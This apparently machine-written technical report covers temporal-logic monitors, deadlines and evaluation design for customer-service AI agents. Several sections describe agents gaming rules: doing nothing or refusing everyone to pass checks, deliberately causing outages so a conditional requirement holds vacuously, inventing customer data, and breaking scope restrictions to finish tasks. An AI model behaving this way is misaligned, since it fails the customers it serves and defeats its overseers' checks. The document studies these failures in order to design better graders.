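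The formula F answer is a guarantee property, and a run that violates it has no bad prefix. The formula F≤k answer depends only on the run's opening event and the k events after it. Once a monitor has read those, its verdict is final, so F≤k answer is both a safety and a guarantee property. Conversely, Kupferman explains in *Variations on Safety* (2014) that if only finitely many different events can occur, then for every property in both classes, some fixed number of steps decides every run. If customers could write "answer me within n steps" for any n, a rule that the opening request must be answered on time could still be decided on each run after finitely many steps, but no single number of steps would be enough for all runs.

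With a deadline, the response requirement becomes G(request → F≤k answer). Any run that violates it contains a request followed by k steps without an answer, and the run up to that point is a bad prefix. The deadline therefore turns a recurrence property into a safety property. The new requirement isn't a guarantee property, because a later request may still go unanswered.

### A countdown monitor

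A monitor for this rule needs one counter, which is off at the start.

- On a refund or an escalation, switch the counter off.
- On a request while the counter is off, set it to k.
- On any other event while the counter is running, including another request, lower it by 1. If it reaches 0, report a violation.

Here is the monitor at work with k = 3:

| Event read | Counter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
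| request | 3 | undecided |
| idle | 2 | undecided |
| escalate | off | undecided |
| request | 3 | undecided |
| authenticate | 2 | undecided |
| request | 1 | undecided |
| idle | 0 | violated |

The third request doesn't reset the counter, because the second request's deadline comes first. One counter is enough because a single answer settles all open requests. If each request needs its own answer, the monitor needs a counter for each open request.

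Kupferman describes another design, in which a monitor keeps the most recent events and looks for a forbidden pattern. This works because every violation fits into a window of k + 1 consecutive events. Many monitors can share one record of recent events, which saves memory when a shop has many deadline rules.

Large values of k cause more trouble in verification. A deadline of 10,000 steps, written out in full, contains 10,000 X operators, and its automaton may also be very large. *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) addresses this problem for tools that generate controllers automatically.

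### When "eventually" already implies a limit

If the shop has proved only that every run eventually reaches an answer, a limit on the wait sometimes follows without further work. It follows if the agent starts from a given state, it has finitely many possible next states at each step, and no fairness assumption excludes any of its infinite paths. There is then a single number k such that every run reaches an answer within k steps.

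To see why, assume that no such k exists. Then the agent can produce prefixes of every length without an answer.

1. The agent has finitely many possible first steps, so at least one of them must begin answerless prefixes of unlimited length. Take that step.
2. The same is true of the next step, for the same reason. Take a step that again leaves answerless continuations of unlimited length.
3. Repeating this forever produces an infinite run with no answer, which contradicts the assumption that every run reaches one.

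This is a *compactness* argument. The agent's runs form a compact set, and the open sets "an answer by step 1", "an answer by step 2" and so on cover it. By compactness, finitely many of these sets are enough, and the largest gives k.

The argument shows that a limit exists but not how large it is. In a finite model, the number of states is a valid limit, because any longer stretch without an answer would contain a loop that the agent could repeat forever. The refund agent has 48 reachable states, so this method gives a limit of 48 steps, although the counter shows that 11 are enough. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a capped output length also has finitely many possible outputs at each step, but there are so many possible conversations that counting them gives no useful limit.

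The argument fails at its last step under a fairness assumption. Suppose the agent escalates through the unreliable ticketing service, and we assume that the service eventually replies. For every k, some permitted run contains k failures before the first reply. These runs converge to one in which the service fails forever, but the fairness assumption excludes that run. There is therefore no contradiction, and the number of failures before the first reply has no upper bound.

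The argument also requires finitely many choices at each step. In the earlier example where customers may extend their claims, every run reaches an answer, but a longer list of items can always make the wait longer, so no single deadline holds for every run.

Even an agent with no choices may lack a common limit for *all* requests in a run. Suppose it rereads every earlier case before it answers, one case per step. Each customer then waits longer than the last, and the waits grow without bound. The compactness argument gives a limit for each state in which a request may arrive, but this agent's memory grows, so there are infinitely many such states. If there were finitely many, the shop could use the largest of their limits for every request.

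Persistence requirements can lack a time limit even when the model is finite and there are no fairness assumptions. *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, gives a three-state example. In the refund agent's version, the agent may idle for any length of time, escalate once, and then idle forever. All its runs satisfy FG idle, including the one in which it never escalates. But the escalation may come at step k + 1 for any k, so no fixed number of steps guarantees that the permanent idling has begun. The compactness argument doesn't apply because no prefix can confirm that the idling is permanent. A supervisor who has proved that an agent stops "eventually and for good" therefore can't infer a time by which it will have stopped.

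### Limits that exist but are not known

In many systems a limit surely exists, but nobody knows it when writing the rule. Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* (1998) proposes a fairness assumption for such cases. Ordinary fairness permits the ticketing service to fail once before its first reply, twice before its second, and so on without limit. *Finitary fairness* requires each run to have some number k such that the service never fails more than k times in a row.

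They justify the stronger assumption by arguing that real schedulers, the programs that decide which process runs next, usually satisfy it. A fair, deterministic scheduler with finite memory can't postpone a waiting process for more steps than it has memory states, because it would then return to an earlier state and could postpone the process forever. Finitary fairness also describes processors whose speeds stay within fixed but unknown limits.

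*Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) discusses the same idea as a requirement on the system itself, that for some number b, every request gets its response within b steps. For a fixed b, this is a safety property. With b unknown it isn't, because a run that leaves a request open forever has no bad prefix, since the wait in any prefix is within some limit. In Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy it is a persistence property, since the waits have a limit exactly when, from some point on, the longest wait so far never increases. No finite automaton can recognise it, because the longest wait can be any number of steps.

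Finitary fairness simplifies some proofs because the prover can add a counter with an arbitrary starting value, which represents the unknown k. Each failure lowers the counter, so the ranking function falls at every step instead of staying level while the agent waits. A finite-state program satisfies the same temporal formulas under both kinds of fairness, so the choice doesn't affect model checking, but it can change the result for infinite-state and distributed programs. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that, under ordinary fairness, processes in an asynchronous system can't be guaranteed to reach agreement if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger show that agreement can be guaranteed under finitary fairness, however many processes fail. *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems* also assumes finitary fairness, since ordinary fairness was too weak to prove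 that many of its example protocols terminate.

The assumption doesn't suit random failures. If each call to the ticketing service fails independently with probability 1/10, a reply eventually comes with probability 1, but over infinitely many calls, streaks of failures of every length also occur with probability 1. Alur and Henzinger acknowledge in a footnote that schedulers that choose at random are fair with probability 1 and finitarily fair with probability 0. The same exception may apply to a language model that samples its next action.

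*Promptness*, which Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi introduced, is stricter than requiring a limit for each run, because a single limit k must cover all the runs of a system. Suppose an agent picks a number at the start of each run and then takes exactly that many steps to produce each answer. Each run has a limit, but if the agent can pick any number, no k covers every run, so the system isn't prompt.

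Promptness can't be expressed as a set of runs. In any run where the agent escalates, it does so after some definite number of steps, so checking runs one at a time never reveals a failure. A finite collection of logs can't show whether promptness holds either, because it is compatible both with a very large k and with no k at all.

Promptness can still be checked on a finite model, and Kupferman and colleagues show that this is no harder, in complexity class, than checking ordinary temporal formulas. To generate a prompt controller without searching for k, they require the controller to colour each step green or red, to keep changing colour forever, and to meet every prompt requirement no later than the step immediately after the next block of one colour. If the controller has n states, no block can be longer than n + 1 steps, because a longer one would contain a loop that the controller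 could repeat forever without changing colour. Every wait therefore ends within 2n + 2 steps.

### Deadlines on a clock

Customers care about minutes, not steps. Suppose each event carries a time, and the shop requires an answer within 60 seconds of every request. This looks like a safety property, but consider two runs in which no answer ever comes:

- A request arrives at 0 seconds, and endless idle events follow, all at 0 seconds.
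- A request arrives at 0 seconds, and idle events follow at 30, 45, 52.5 seconds and so on, each halving the time left.

Both runs break the rule, but neither has a bad prefix, because the clock never reaches 60 and an answer at the next event would still be in time. The rule is therefore not a safety property. It isn't a liveness property either, because "request at 0, idle at 61" is a bad prefix.

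No real clock behaves like this, so *Temporal Specification and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Henzinger, 1991) defines safety *relative to* an assumption. A property is safe relative to an assumption if every run that satisfies the assumption but violates the property has a prefix that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying both. Here the assumption is that time never runs backwards and eventually passes every limit. Under this assumption, any run that breaks the 60-second rule contains an event after the deadline, with no answer before the deadline, and the prefix up to that event has no continuation that satisfies both.

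A deadline rule still depends on a liveness property, that time eventually passes every limit, but the clock's advance is easier to trust than the agent. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the shift towards safety to this implicit "liveliness" of time. It also lets people write the rule in the natural form "an answer comes within a minute" and prove it with the simpler methods for safety. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable*, prove that an algorithm can decide whether some timed run satisfies a given formula in a language that includes time-limited responses.

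A monitor for deadlines needs its own timer. If it checks the clock only when the agent logs an event, and the agent hangs during a tool call, no further event arrives and the monitor never reports the missed deadline.

An enforcer can't stop time from passing, so even with a timer it can't prevent a missed deadline just by blocking actions. It can enforce some other rules about time this way, such as an example from Basin and colleagues in which nobody may log in for three time units after a failure. An enforcer that can insert actions can meet a deadline by escalating shortly before time runs out, provided it starts early enough for the escalation to finish in time and the ticketing service works.

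### Step limits, token budgets and timeouts

Developers usually limit agents in one of three ways, and each limit counts something different.

| Limit | What it counts | When the count stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | calls to the model or to tools | while a call hangs |
| Token budget | pieces of text the model processes | while the agent waits for a tool |
| Timeout | seconds | never, if the timer runs independently |

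A shop that wants an answer within five minutes therefore needs a timeout, even if the agent already has a step limit. Nested limits also multiply, so an agent allowed five rounds of ten calls each can make 50 calls before it stops.

All three limits can ensure that the agent stops, but the customer still has no answer unless an automatic escalation follows, as in the refund program. If nobody else is ready to take over a task, such as writing a report, reaching the limit only shows that the work is unfinished.

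A missed deadline also doesn't show that the agent would have failed with more time, since it may have been one step from finishing. GPT-5.4-mini completed fewer airline tasks in *Soteria*'s repeated runs, perhaps partly because those runs allowed fewer planning attempts, but results also vary by chance.

### Choosing k

The limit can't be shorter than the shortest compliant route to the goal. A new customer's refund takes at least three steps after the request, because the agent must authenticate the customer, confirm the details and pay. With a limit of k = 2, the agent would have to escalate every such case.

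Above that minimum, the choice of deadline depends on how long the agent takes when it isn't stuck. Suppose the shop lets the agent handle 100 test requests with no step limit. It answers 40 after 4 steps, 30 after 6, 15 after 10, 8 after 20 and 2 after 40. An engineer has confirmed from the code that the other 5 are stuck in a loop. The shop wants to escalate any request still open after k steps. Each step costs 1 unit and each escalation costs 30.

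| k | Sound cases cut off | Cases escalated | Steps used | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 | 60 | 400 | 2,200 |
| 6 | 25 | 30 | 520 | 1,420 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 640 | 1,090 |
| 20 | 2 | 7 | 790 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 930 | 1,080 |

At k = 20, for example, the 93 cases that finish in time use 650 steps and the other 7 use 20 each, for a total of 790. The seven escalations add 210 units, bringing the total to 1,000. This is the lowest total in the table, and values of k between the rows add waiting time without completing more cases.

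Raising the limit from 20 to 40 steps would save two sound cases from escalation, but the five stuck customers would each wait another 20 steps for a human. The higher limit is worthwhile only if an escalation costs more than 70 units. If an escalation costs only 10 units, the best limit falls to 10 steps.

Of the 30 cases still open after 6 steps, only 5 are stuck, so an alarm at that point usually means that the agent is slow. After 20 steps, 5 of the 7 cases still open are stuck. The shop could therefore warn staff at 10 steps and escalate automatically at 20.

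This calculation requires records from runs with a generous limit. Logs collected under a limit of 20 would show seven unfinished cases, but not that two of them needed only 20 more steps. A new model or a slower tool can change completion times, so the shop would have to repeat the test after each such change.

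## Agents that satisfy safety rules by doing nothing

The shop's deadline rule is a safety property that an agent breaks by doing nothing, because the customer's time runs out. Most of the shop's other safety rules are prohibitions, which an idle agent satisfies.

This follows from the definition of safety. Suppose a safety rule allows idling, in the sense that an idle step or a new request never turns an acceptable log into a bad prefix. Then a do-nothing agent satisfies the rule on every run:

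1. The empty log isn't a bad prefix, provided that at least one run satisfies the rule.
2. While the agent does nothing, only idle steps and requests extend the log, so it never becomes a bad prefix.
3. Any run that breaks a safety property has a bad prefix. This run has none, so it satisfies the rule.

The third step fails for the settlement rule, which an idle agent can break without a bad prefix.

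The proof applies to each prohibition separately, so it also applies to a list of any length. If the shop wrote a hundred prohibitions, an agent that crashed on startup would comply with all of them. A careful agent would too, so the shop couldn't distinguish the two by their compliance rates.

Manna and Pnueli give a classic example of processes that share a resource. If a specification requires only that no two processes use the resource at once, a program that never grants any process access satisfies it. Adding a liveness property, that every process that requests the resource eventually gets it, rules that program out. They claim that the specification then admits only satisfactory solutions. This slightly overstates the result, since the property doesn't limit how long a process might wait.

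### Rules that inaction breaks

An idle agent can still violate some safety rules, because the environment can break them by itself. For example, if the agent does nothing, arriving customers can push the number of open requests past the limit of three. An agent that handles requests promptly can stay within the limit as long as customers don't arrive too fast.

An agent that stops halfway through a task can also break a safety rule that it would have satisfied by never starting. Suppose the agent has to unlock an account to change an address, and a rule requires it to lock the account again within five steps. An agent that never unlocks the account satisfies the rule, but one that unlocks it and then goes idle breaks it.

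### Refusals that count as answers

The settlement rule rules out the silent agent but not one that escalates every case. Suppose the shop adds an event *refuse*, in which the agent tells a customer it won't pay, and counts this as an answer. An agent that refuses everyone then satisfies the authentication rule, the settlement rule and any deadline of one step or more.

The shop can't simply stop counting refusals, because some customers aren't entitled to a refund. Instead, it has to state when a refusal is right. If the state records whether the open request is *eligible*, the rule is

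G(refuse → ¬eligible).

The rule against wrongful refusals is a safety property, since the first wrongful refusal breaks it. The silent agent satisfies it but breaks the settlement rule. The agent that refuses everyone satisfies the settlement rule but breaks the rule against wrongful refusals as soon as an eligible customer arrives. The two rules together exclude both agents.

Someone still has to decide which requests are eligible, and an agent can still escalate everything. A cap on escalations would prevent that, but an agent that had reached the cap would have to decide cases it can't judge.

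### Vacuity checking

An agent that never pays refunds satisfies G(refund → O authenticate) only because the rule's condition is never met. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, and it is well known in hardware verification. *Vacuity in Testing*, by Ball and Kupferman, quotes Beer and colleagues' experience that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Beer and colleagues added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment, but *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

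Kupferman and Vardi developed a general method for detecting vacuity. It replaces one part of the formula with "false", or with "true" if the part is under an odd number of negations. This makes the formula as hard to satisfy as possible. If the system also satisfies the new formula, the replaced part played no role in the original pass.

| Rule | Replacement | Resulting formula | Who satisfies it |
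|---|---|---|---|
| G(refund → O authenticate) | authenticate by false | G ¬refund | an agent that never pays |
| G(request → F answer) | answer by false | G ¬request | any agent, if no customer ever comes |
| G(request → F answer) | request by true | GF answer | an agent that keeps escalating, asked or not |
| G(request → F(refund ∨ escalate)) | refund by false | G(request → F escalate) | an agent that escalates every case |

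The last row shows that the check can detect blanket escalation, but only if the formula lists refunds and escalations separately.

Replacing one occurrence at a time can miss a rule that requires nothing, such as G(idle ∨ ¬idle). The two replacements give G ¬idle and G idle, and an agent that sometimes works and sometimes idles satisfies neither. A second version of the check replaces every occurrence of a part with the same arbitrary proposition x. Since G(x ∨ ¬x) always holds, this version reports the rule as vacuous. Ball and Kupferman note that detecting vacuity in linear temporal logic is in the same complexity class as model checking.

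They also adapt the idea to testing. Vacuity is *strong* if no run of the system would exercise some part of the rule, and *weak* if the tests merely didn't exercise it, in which case the shop may just need more tests. For a rule written as a monitor, a set of tests passes vacuously if it would still pass after someone deleted one of the monitor's arrows. In the monitor for the authentication rule, a refund follows an arrow from the node *checked* back to itself. If no test log contains a refund after an authentication, the tests would still pass without that arrow, so they haven't shown that the agent can pay a refund properly.

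A vacuity check detects agents that never take an action, but not agents that rarely take it. An agent that refunds one customer in a million and ignores the rest violates G ¬refund, so its pass on the authentication rule isn't vacuous.

### Meeting a condition by breaking it

Many requirements have the form "if the assumptions hold, then deliver". For example, GF available → GF progress, from the earlier table, requires the agent to keep making progress if a tool is available again and again. If the tool's provider permanently blocks anyone who sends too many calls, an agent can get itself blocked by flooding the tool. The assumption is then false, so the agent meets the requirement without making any further progress.

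The order of events matters too. Suppose a supplier promises that if the identity service never fails, the agent will authenticate every customer before a refund:

G ¬outage → G(refund → O authenticate).

An agent could pay a stranger at step 2 and overload the identity service at step 5. The outage makes the whole formula true, although the service was working when the agent paid. A stricter formula requires the agent to follow the rule until the first outage:

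(refund → O authenticate) W outage.

The payment at step 2 violates this formula, but the formula still allows the agent to cause an outage first and pay strangers afterwards. To prevent that, the shop needs either a separate rule that limits the agent's calls to the service or an assumption whose truth the agent can't influence.

A vacuity check helps only in the extreme case. Replacing the conclusion of the supplier's promise with "false" leaves F outage, meaning that an outage eventually occurs. The check therefore detects an agent that causes an outage on every run, but not one that causes an outage only when it has made a mistake.

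### What a do-nothing agent scores

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench grades an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, by checking the agent's replies for required text. In some tasks the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Requiring an agent to pass a task on every repeated attempt doesn't lower the do-nothing agent's score, because it behaves identically each time. An agent that printed the whole database scored slightly higher, with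 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks.

On those tasks, the grader effectively checked only the prohibition "don't change the database". A response requirement that the customer with the non-refundable ticket also receive a reply would have failed the silent agent. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers therefore includes reporting how trivial agents score.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) builds this precaution into a system in which a language model writes the graders, called verifiers. The system instructs the model to write verifiers that fail any attempt that does nothing or merely claims success. Before delivering a verifier, the system tests it on an attempt known to be wrong, such as the untouched initial state of the task. If the verifier accepts that attempt, the system has the model write a new verifier.

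Zhang and colleagues compared these verifiers' verdicts with the official ones on 166 attempts at 58 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The attempts included empty runs and runs with the last database change removed. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for the best of seven general coding tools. Zhang and colleagues don't report separately how often the verifiers rejected inaction. They also removed wrong attempts that the official verifier had accepted, so the comparison can't show whether the new verifiers would catch a do-nothing agent that the official one misses.

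### Blocking violations without gaining safe completions

A guard that blocks forbidden actions can raise compliance without helping the agent finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured both compliance and task completion on τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It compared a plain agent with two versions in which the same model also planned and checked each action. One of these versions included the company's policy rules in the checking prompt. Each design was run three times with each model on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, for a total of 2,970 runs.

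Their main measure is the *safe success rate*. Let Rᵢ be 1 if run i ends with the correct database and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains at least one violation. Over n runs, the rate is

(1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

The table compares the plain agent (first figure) with the version that checked the policy rules.

| Model | Tasks | Successful runs | Safe and successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
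| GPT-OSS-20B | airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe success was below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, design and domain, and 5.3% in the other. It was already close to zero without any checks, so the checks didn't cause the low figures. However, the checks didn't improve safe success much, and they multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8.

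For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94.1% of the model's non-compliant proposals. Yet with the policy rules in the checking prompt, about 72 of the 345 retail runs succeeded with a violation. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs of the entire study. So the checker must have approved a violating action in at least 44 of the 72 runs. Missed violations add up over a run, but not enough to explain this. If a run contained ten violating proposals and the checker had a 94% chance of catching each, the run would still have about a 54% chance of being clean. The checker probably applied a narrower standard than the later audit.

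Made-up data accounted for most of the violations. In one retail run of the plain agent, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted this, and the agent completed the task. The call looks like a normal identity lookup if a checker examines only the call itself. Sah and colleagues suggest instead having a program reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result.

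Agents in the study also seldom recovered after a blocked action, but the near-zero recovery rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail rests on only three safety rejections. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that nobody has replicated the study. Agent-C, the guard that uses a solver, nearly quadrupled the share of retail runs that were both completed and compliant with another small model, Qwen3-8B. The two studies define violations differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a small model can evidently benefit from a guard.

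The safe success rate alone doesn't solve the problem of inaction. A do-nothing agent commits no violations, so its safe success rate would equal its τ-bench score of 38% on airline tasks and 6.0% on retail tasks. It would beat every agent Sah and colleagues tested.

### Finishing the task by breaking the rules

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by breaking the rules to complete its task. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent can reach the goal only by doing something its instructions forbid. In one task, the agent has to find a code in a helpdesk ticket it can't open. It could reassign the ticket to itself, but its instructions tell it not to change who owns a ticket, so it should stop without the code.

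Each agent also attempted the tasks without the restriction to measure its capability, which ranged from 12.2% to 81.1% across eight models. With the restriction, between 34.4% and 86.7% of runs complied. Obtaining the code proves a violation, but an agent can also violate the restriction without finding the code, so a language model read the remaining runs and flagged 331 more violations. A blinded audit found that this judge sometimes flagged compliant runs but missed none of the 36 violations checked, so the true compliance rates may be somewhat higher. Caldwell and colleagues expect fewer violations on ordinary tasks, where there is a permitted way to reach the goal.

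Capability and compliance are reported separately so that a weak model doesn't look safe just because it never gets far enough to risk breaking a rule. A do-nothing agent would score 100% for compliance and 0% for capability. Higher capability doesn't necessarily mean lower compliance, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 35.6 points higher on compliance.

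Graders can miss violations even when the agent has completed its task. A correct run makes the requested change (the *postcondition*) and leaves everything else alone (the *frame condition*). The frame condition is a prohibition, so an idle agent satisfies it. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) added errors to correct runs to test whether the two benchmarks' graders check both conditions.

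The graders caught every confirmed omission or wrong value but missed several unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to three coworkers, and the grader accepted a run that sent one request twice. Repeating the last change in 48 AppWorld tasks produced six confirmed errors of this kind, all from two task templates. In WorkArena, a grader that ran once after the agent submitted a form passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

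Abrich fixed the AppWorld graders by making them count the new records. The new versions rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. These figures don't show how common such loopholes are, because Abrich designed the errors after reading the graders' code.

### Scoring safe completion

Safety and liveness requirements are each easy to satisfy alone, so evaluators have to check both on the same run. If separate averages show that 60% of runs complete the task and 70% comply with the rules, the share that do both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

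The joint score also needs a grader that gives no credit when an agent does nothing, and a separate count of refusals. Suppose the shop tests four agents on 100 refund requests, 60 eligible and 40 ineligible. The silent agent does nothing, the refuser refuses everyone, and the reckless agent pays everyone without authenticating them. The careful agent authenticates customers, pays 50 of the eligible ones and refuses the 40 ineligible ones, but it also refuses 10 eligible customers by mistake.

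| | Silent | Refuser | Reckless | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that follow the authentication rule | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Runs with the correct final database | 40 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Safe successes, judged by the database | 40 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Safe successes, if a reply is also required | 0 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| Eligible customers paid safely, out of 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Eligible customers refused, out of 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

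Requiring a reply lowers the silent agent's score to 0 but leaves the refuser's at 40. The last two rows show that the refuser earned those 40 points without helping any eligible customers. Its joint score also depends on the mix of requests. If only 6 of the 100 customers were ineligible, the same behaviour would score 6.

Under the safe success rate, an agent that gives up harmlessly gets the same score as one that breaks a rule and then fails. Sah and colleagues report unsafe successes separately, but not unsafe failures, which can be frequent. On airline tasks, GLM-4-9B used made-up or unsupported data in 68.9% of runs and completed the task in only about 27%, so at least 40% of runs were unsafe failures. The shop therefore also needs the violation rate over all runs. That rate still counts a five-euro refund to the wrong person the same as the disclosure of every customer's address.

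Reporting refusals separately requires someone to decide which ones were justified. If that person misreads the refund policy in the same way as the agent, they will count wrongful refusals as justified.

A test can't run forever, so "completed" always means within some limit. The plain GLM-4-9B agent finished 14.7% of airline tasks within 10 turns and 28.7% within 30. Anyone comparing two agents has to give both the same limit, or they may mistake a slow agent for one that does nothing.

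## Learning a policy that meets a temporal requirement

A grader that scores finished runs can also help train an agent. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from a *reward*, a number it receives after each step. Designers usually write the reward by hand, and may have to change it whenever the environment changes. A temporal formula describes the task itself, so a program might be able to derive the reward from the formula.

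The standard model is a *Markov decision process*. It has finitely many states and actions, and the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and has to learn from samples. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy for a formula is the one most likely to produce a run that satisfies the formula.

### From a formula to a reward

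Ordinary learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. But the value of an escalation under the settlement rule, G(request → F answer), depends on whether a request is open. An automaton supplies the missing memory:

| At node | on request | on refund or escalate | on any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | go to waiting | stay (accepting) | stay (accepting) |
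| waiting | stay | go to clear (accepting) | stay |

In this automaton, arrows are accepting instead of nodes. A run satisfies the rule exactly when it follows accepting arrows infinitely often. The training program runs the automaton alongside the environment and treats each pair of environment state and node as one state of a larger process, the *product*. It gives a reward on accepting arrows and applies an ordinary learning algorithm.

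According to *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025), the first methods of this kind relied on a model of the environment. Later ones, such as *reward machines* (automata that assign rewards to their transitions), don't need one.

A deterministic Büchi automaton can't express persistence properties such as FG idle. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) instead uses automata that guess once and are deterministic from then on. In the product of the automaton and the environment, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. Unrestricted guessing wouldn't work, because the right guess might depend on future events.

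### A reward that prefers the wrong policy

Suppose customers with valid claims are always waiting, and the requirement is GF refund. The environment has two states, *open* and *blocked*, depending on whether the payment service accepts the agent's calls. While it is open, the agent has two methods:

- *Careful*: each step produces a refund with probability 1/10, and the service stays open.
- *Fast*: every step produces a refund, but after each one the service blocks the agent forever with probability 1/100.

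The automaton for GF refund needs only one node, so the product has the same two states. An agent that always uses the careful method satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent that always uses the fast method has probability 0.99ⁿ of avoiding a block for n steps. This tends to zero as n grows, so the agent satisfies the formula with probability 0.

If each refund gives a reward of 1, and a reward i steps away is discounted to γⁱ for some γ below 1, the expected total reward is 0.1/(1 − γ) for the careful method and 1/(1 − 0.99γ) for the fast method.

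| Discount factor γ | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 100.0 | 91.0 |

The careful method earns more only when γ exceeds about 0.9989. If the probability of a block is p instead of 1/100, γ has to exceed 9/(9 + p). So no single γ is right for every p, and the agent doesn't know p.

Cleverer rewards don't remove the problem, even for the simple requirement F goal. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe a small environment and prove that, for any reward machine and any discount factor, some transition probabilities make the reward-maximizing policy less likely to reach the goal than another policy.

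Even a discount factor very close to 1 can favor the wrong policy. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that always follows an accepting arrow once every ten steps with one that has a 1/2 chance of following an accepting arrow at every step and a 1/2 chance of never following one. The second policy receives five times as much reward per step on average, but it satisfies the formula only half the time.

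Their remedy is to give a reward at most once per run. After each accepting arrow, the training run ends with probability 1 − ζ and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise it continues without a reward. Steps without an accepting arrow don't reduce the expected reward, so a policy isn't penalized for being slow. In the refund example, the careful method eventually collects the reward with probability 1, whatever ζ is. The fast method collects it with probability (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ), which is 0.92 for ζ = 0.9 and 0.50 for ζ = 0.99.

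Hahn and colleagues prove that every environment has a threshold for ζ above which any policy that maximises the chance of this reward also maximises the chance of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. Otherwise the threshold depends on the environment. Suppose the careful method needs a set-up step that fails permanently in one case out of ten. With ζ = 0.9, the fast method then has a slightly higher chance of the reward, 0.92 against 0.90, although it almost surely violates the formula.

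They tested the method on 21 models with at most 122 states, and a model checker confirmed the probabilities the method learned. In one model, one policy is certain to satisfy the formula and another is certain to fail after a long series of accepting arrows. In theory any ζ separates the two, but at low values the learning algorithm rated them equally. Its estimate for the failing policy reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

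### How many samples are enough

The shop can't use a threshold that depends on unknown probabilities to decide when to stop training. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked whether any algorithm could offer a firmer guarantee, known as *PAC* ("probably approximately correct"). For every ε and δ, the algorithm would have to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs could grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This limit would have to hold in every environment, whatever the transition probabilities.

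They prove that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula.

To see why F goal fails, suppose the agent can send a case to a human through either of two queues, and the requirement is F delivered. An attempt usually has no effect, but with probability p it permanently delivers the case if made through one queue, or permanently deletes it if made through the other. The agent doesn't know which queue is which. If it keeps trying the same queue, the effect eventually occurs, however small p is, so the right queue satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the wrong queue with probability 0.

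Until the agent has seen a delivery or a deletion in training, it can only guess. N attempts pass without either with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 if p is small enough. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 161 samples if p is 1/100, and at least 16,094 if p is 1/10,000. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of samples is enough for all environments. The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

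The same queues defeat the safety property G ¬deleted. For every other formula that isn't finitary, the proof builds a similar pair of environments:

- If the formula isn't a guarantee property, the agent can repeat some loop that satisfies it, but a rare event can turn the run into a violation after any number of rounds.
- If the formula isn't a safety property, the agent can repeat some loop that violates it, but a rare event can still rescue the run after any number of rounds.

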